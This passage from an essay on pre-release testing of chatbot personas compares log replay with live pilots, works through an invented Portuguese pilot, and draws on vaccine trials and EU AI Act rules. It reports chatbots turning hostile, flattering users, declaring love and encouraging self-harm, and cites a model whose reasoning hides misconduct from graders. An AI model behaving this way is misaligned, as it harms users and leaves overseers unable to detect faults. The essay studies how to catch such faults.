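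Lu and colleagues found that how close a model was to its Assistant persona depended mainly on the user's latest message. This gives some reason for optimism, because a replay preserves real users' messages exactly. If users told the old model about their loneliness at turn 40, the candidate model will have to answer them. But a persona can also prompt messages that users wouldn't otherwise have written. For example, if the old model never declared its love to a user, the logs contain no replies to such a declaration.

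Developers can fill part of this gap with simulated users, as OpenAI does in its mental health tests. However, OpenAI made the conversations it used to test GPT-6 Astra unusually difficult, and says the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. Such tests can show that a persona is possible, but not how many people will encounter it.

### What the graders and the records leave out

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that the forecast was right. Suppose a grader recognises only half of all manipulative replies. The developer forecasts 10 per 100,000, measures 10 after release, and concludes that its forecast was perfect, although the real rate is 20. If the grader doesn't recognise a persona at all, the forecast and the measured rate are both zero.

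Graders also rely on the candidate's written reasoning to recognise some faults, such as stating something the model has reason to think is false. This works only if that reasoning is honest and legible. According to OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* therefore treats the model's better record as little reassurance, and calls apparent good behaviour combined with a greater ability to hide misconduct "exactly the scary combination". Unreliable reasoning could matter a lot when graders are looking for a manipulative persona, but it matters less for an openly hostile one, because insults are visible in the reply.

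The records are selective. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, workplace accounts, attached files and use through other companies' software. Someone who confides in a chatbot about an affair or a breakdown may well be more likely than average to withhold consent or choose a temporary chat. If so, the replay contains too few of the conversations in which personas tend to drift. The check after release wouldn't reveal this error, because it has the same exclusions.

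Records also go out of date. The rates of many faults varied more from week to week while a single model was in public use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt and other settings during those periods. The researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would help, but past conversations can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked.

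### Replay or live pilot?

| | Replay | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One large set-up, then computing for each run | Recruitment, monitoring and support for each trial |
| Users exposed to the new model | None | Everyone who takes part |
| Speed | Limited by how fast the developer can generate and grade replies | Limited by how long people take to use the model |
| What it can reveal | Faults in a single reply to a familiar kind of message | Those faults, and also drift, users' reactions and the use of new features |

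A replay's greatest practical advantage is that a developer can repeat it. If OpenAI changes a system prompt the night before a launch, it can rerun the same conversations on the system it is about to release. A live pilot would have to start over, and few companies would delay a launch for that. The developer can also test two versions of a model on identical conversations, so differences between groups of users don't affect the comparison. And it can cover more conversations by paying for more computing, without putting more people at risk. The method still uses people's private conversations, though. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and reported only overall rates, but the users presumably didn't know their conversations were being used this way.

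Only a live pilot can show what a persona does to people over time. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, which regenerated replies could not have shown. Users in a live pilot can also complain about faults that nobody thought to include in a grader's instructions.

Replay also requires earlier conversations of the same kind. When OpenAI introduced group conversations in ChatGPT, it had no earlier ones to replay, so it had to learn from real groups. Microsoft was in the same position when Sydney got its first users in 2020. By late 2022, though, Microsoft had at least a year of people's conversations with the chatbot, including quarrels, and could have had each new model respond to them before the February 2023 launch.

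## How should a pilot be designed so that a clean result means something?

Suppose an American company has built a general chatbot, Tern, and wants to try it in Portugal before a wide release that should bring a million conversations a day. The company has already replayed old conversations through Tern and fixed the faults it found. It still doesn't know how Tern behaves in long conversations shaped by its own replies, or how people react to it. The example and its numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the five conditions require in practice: the behaviour must occur, and the company must record it, recognise it, act on it and release the system it tested.

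### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before anyone in Portugal gets access, the company lists the persona faults it will look for: hostility, flattery, declarations of love, encouraging dependence, supporting delusions and encouraging self-harm. It defines each one and gives borderline examples in Portuguese. Two Portuguese-speaking reviewers then label the same 200 transcripts separately. If they often disagree, the company rewrites the definitions.

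The list helps reviewers recognize a problem, which is the third condition, since Microsoft's team apparently had no category for Sydney's hostility. It takes a few weeks to prepare and can make reviewers overlook anything that isn't on it, so they also need a category for replies that seem wrong but match nothing listed.

The fourth condition is that the company acts on what it finds, so it then sets the rate at which each fault would block the launch. For hostility, it chooses one conversation in 10,000, which would be about 100 hostile conversations a day after release.

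Flattery needs a different test, because users rarely complain about it. The company takes 1,000 messages in which participants ask Tern to assess their own plans, rewrites each message so that the plan belongs to a stranger, and compares Tern's answers to the two versions. If Tern approves of more than 5 per cent of the plans only when they are the user's own, the company postpones the launch, however good the ratings are. With 1,000 messages, the company can estimate a rate near 5 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points.

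One confirmed case of encouraging self-harm stops the pilot at once. But finding no cases would prove little, since the company would need about 3 million clean conversations to show that the rate was below one in a million. It has to rely mainly on offline tests for this fault.

Limits set before the pilot can force a company to hold back a product that most people like, even if the limits were based on thin evidence. But if the company waits for the results before choosing limits, the launch date will be close and everyone will have a reason to be lenient.

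### How many conversations, and with whom?

If 30,000 conversations contain no hostility, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below its limit. But a rule that allows no hostile conversations would reject a model that turns hostile once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the limit, about a quarter of the time. If the company allows one hostile conversation, it needs 48,000 conversations for the same confidence, but that model would pass 92 per cent of the time.

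These figures assume that the company spots every hostile conversation. To test this, it plants 200 transcripts with known faults among those that its automated grader reads. If the grader finds 160 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of real cases too, and the pilot needs 60,000 conversations to make up for that. Real faults may be subtler than the planted ones, in which case 60,000 is too few.

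The company recruits 6,000 adults, who have an average of ten conversations each over eight weeks. It could get the same total from 600 enthusiasts, but that group might include nobody with the habits that trigger the fault. Even with 6,000 people, a model at the blocking rate would pass about 11 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent, if only one user in 1,000 provokes hostility and does so in a tenth of their conversations.

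These numbers are meant to meet the first condition, that the behaviour occurs during the pilot. Using them delays the company by two months, during which a competitor may launch first.

### Long conversations and difficult people

If one conversation in 100 goes past 15 turns, the main sample will contain only about 600 long ones. The company therefore asks some participants to use Tern, with its memory switched on, for things that take a long time, such as planning a wedding or arguing about football. It collects another 3,000 long conversations this way, at least 300 of which must go past 100 turns.

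The company reports the results for long conversations separately, because mixing them into the main sample would exaggerate how common long conversations are. If all 3,000 long conversations are clean, the rate of hostility in long conversations is probably below one in 1,000. For the 300 longest, the company can say only that the rate is probably below one in 100.

Reviewers read all 3,000 themselves, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each, or about 12 weeks of one person's working time. The quota makes long conversations more common in the pilot but doesn't make them fully realistic, because people the company has paid to keep talking are a poor substitute for people who can't stop.

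The company also hires 100 Portuguese speakers to provoke Tern. They correct it about recent news, compare it to a rival, flirt with it and ask whether it is conscious. Some have worked on crisis helplines and write as a distressed person might. These testers would probably have found Sydney's hostility quickly, since the known complaints from India began with this sort of provocation.

Results from testers who are trying to cause a fault can't be used to estimate how common it is. When a tester succeeds, engineers send Tern the same messages 1,000 times and in different wordings. The company blocks the launch if the fault recurs easily and an ordinary user might plausibly write something similar. That leaves room for argument, but if any successful provocation blocked the launch, probably no chatbot would be released.

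### Reading, stopping and starting again

The company meets the second condition, that it records the behaviour, by keeping every transcript. The grader checks them all, and reviewers read those it flags, a random sample of the rest, and every conversation that led to a complaint. Participants can complain in Portuguese using a button beside each reply, and a Portuguese speaker reads each complaint, with the conversation attached, within one working day. The company needs both the grader and the complaints, because users don't report every fault and the grader checks only for faults on its list.

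One named person, who doesn't run the product or earn a bonus from its launch, can stop the pilot and must approve the wide release in writing. The chief executive can overrule that person only by giving written reasons. A veto like this would have forced OpenAI to respond to its testers' unease about GPT-4o. The veto can also delay good products, and a company employee may hesitate to use it.

For the fifth condition, the company decides beforehand which changes require a new trial.

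| Change after the pilot | What the company must do before release |
|---|---|
| New model, or further training of the same one | Replay, then a full new pilot |
| New instructions about tone, character or engagement | Replay, then two weeks with the provocateurs |
| Longer conversations, or a new form of memory | Repeat the long-conversation quota |
| New layout or billing system | Nothing |

Fixing a fault found in the pilot also counts as a change. This is probably the rule companies will resent most, because the model they most want to release is the one they have just repaired. If Tern changes every week, the company can't run an eight-week pilot for each change, so it would have to group its changes and release them less often.

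A company that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that hostility was at the blocking rate, and otherwise expected the good model, should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent if Tern passes. If the hostility depends on a few unusual users, the estimate should fall only to about 11 per cent. Both figures apply to adults in Portugal who agreed to take part.

### What drug trials can teach

Drug trials have dealt with the same problem for decades. Researchers usually give a new drug first to 20 to 100 people to learn how the body handles it and what dose is safe. In a second phase, they test it on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. In the third, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 people. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 people had could still affect one in 1,000, so researchers discover many rare side effects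 only after approval, when far more people are taking the drug.

The RotaShield vaccine is a well-documented example. It was designed to protect infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In trials before the United States licensed it in August 1998, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 who got a placebo. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, but officials still listed the condition as a possible side effect and asked for monitoring after approval.

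By July 1999, a national system that accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and parents had received reports of 15 cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers couldn't calculate the rate from the reports alone, because nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported or would have occurred anyway. They had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated infants, and later estimates centred on about one extra case per 10,000 infants vaccinated.

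The trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. Each trial therefore had a good chance of seeing an event that happens in one of every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

A developer could copy the way officials treated those five cases. The cases were too few to justify blocking the vaccine, but enough to show everyone what to look for after release. The November 2022 complaint about Sydney could have served the same purpose.

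The comparison with vaccines fails in an important way. A doctor can't take back a vaccine that an infant has already received, while OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. A chatbot company can therefore reasonably release with less certainty than a drug company if it watches closely and is willing to withdraw the product, although withdrawal doesn't undo harm that users have already suffered.

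The other difference favours medicine, because the vaccine that doctors gave in 1999 was the one the trials had tested, whereas a chatbot may have new instructions within a week of its pilot. Its maker can introduce them without asking a regulator. Drug trials are expensive partly because their results stay useful for years, but a chatbot developer who spent as much on a pilot might get only a few weeks' use from the result.

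### What EU law requires

Portugal is in the European Union, whose AI Act has rules on testing with real people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, includes the changes that took effect in July 2026. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

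Articles 60 and 61 govern such tests for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring. The developer must send a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

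Except in some police uses, participants must give informed consent after learning the test's aims, conditions and expected length. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. The Act also requires protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, which need not mean excluding them.

Several of the rules resemble Tern's design. Qualified people with the necessary "capacity, training and authority" must oversee the test. The developer must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend or end the test. It must also tell the authority the final outcome, and it remains liable for any damage.

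The rules fit persona faults less well. "Serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights, so a suicide that a chatbot encouraged could qualify, but an insult probably wouldn't. The Act also requires that people can reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. That requirement suits a credit score better than a chatbot's declaration of love to a user, which nobody can reverse. These articles set no minimum number of participants or long conversations, so a test could comply with all of them and still have almost no chance of revealing a rare persona.

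The other route is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, in which a developer tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision and an agreed plan. The authority can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. At the end, the developer gets a report on the results, which becomes public only if both sides agree.

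Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. The rules on testing these systems therefore already apply without the definition they depend on, and it is unclear how strictly authorities will enforce them in the meantime.

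Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox, a year later than planned. The detailed rules appeared only in November 2026. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the introduction to those rules, any developer within the Act's scope can apply, and leaving a sandbox isn't approval to sell the system.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts chatbots in a lower-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Articles 60 and 61 wouldn't apply to Tern if it stayed in that tier, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make staying there harder. Under the draft, which isn't binding, a system that its maker presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the maker consistently excludes high-risk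 uses. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Tern could therefore count as high-risk if its maker promotes it as an assistant for every task, including choosing whom to hire.

If Tern isn't high-risk and doesn't enter a sandbox, piloting it with 6,000 people in Portugal would probably count as placing it on the market, and the informed-consent rule would not apply. Under the Act, supplying a system for use in the course of business places it on the market, even if it is free. The exception for real-world testing covers only tests that meet the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

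A/B tests of updates seem to fall outside Article 60 too, even for high-risk systems, because it covers testing before a system reaches the market. Someone who already uses a chatbot could be given a more flattering version without the consent that Article 61 requires. EU data protection law still applies to their conversations. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to every system, but it covers subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which may not include flattery that a model learned by accident.

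### Fairness to the people in the trial

Tern's participants ought to know that they are testers, whether or not the law requires it. Before they start, the company tells them in Portuguese that the product is unfinished, that staff may read what they write, and that Tern may be rude, flatter them or give bad advice. This makes the pilot a little less informative, because people will probably confide less if they know that a stranger may read their messages. The models that Lu and colleagues studied drifted furthest in conversations where people confided. Secrecy would give better data but would expose people to a risk they hadn't accepted. The company should accept less informative results and use the helpline workers to cover some of what participants hold back.

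Critics of regional trials argue that companies choose countries where failure has few consequences for them. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac describe testing technology on people in poorer countries as a form of exploitation. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker, before using them in Britain and the United States.

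Facebook met a similar objection in 2017, when it moved posts from news outlets and other pages out of the main feed in six countries, including Serbia, Bolivia and Cambodia. The Serbian investigative journalist Stevan Dojčinović wrote in the New York Times, under the headline *My Democracy Isn't Your Laboratory*, that the test had cut his organisation off from many of its readers. Facebook ended the test in 2018 and acknowledged complaints that it had made important information harder to reach and hadn't been explained clearly.

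However, local testing also serves local users. A company that tests only in English, in California, will still sell its chatbot in Lisbon and Jakarta, and people there will be the first to discover how it behaves in their languages. Refusing to run pilots in Indonesia wouldn't protect Indonesians if the company launched there anyway.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different trials. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research with human subjects, allows research with a vulnerable group only if it responds to that group's needs and the group stands to benefit from the results. A trial of Tern's Portuguese would pass a similar test if people in Portugal got the corrected product, but it would fail if the company wanted to learn about Tern's character in general and chose Portugal because bad publicity there wouldn't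 reach American newspapers.

Microsoft's trial of Sydney is hard to defend on these grounds. Whatever the company's reasons for choosing India and Indonesia, the user in India who reported the chatbot's hostility bore the risk of the trial but didn't get what should have been its main benefit, a chatbot that no longer insulted people.
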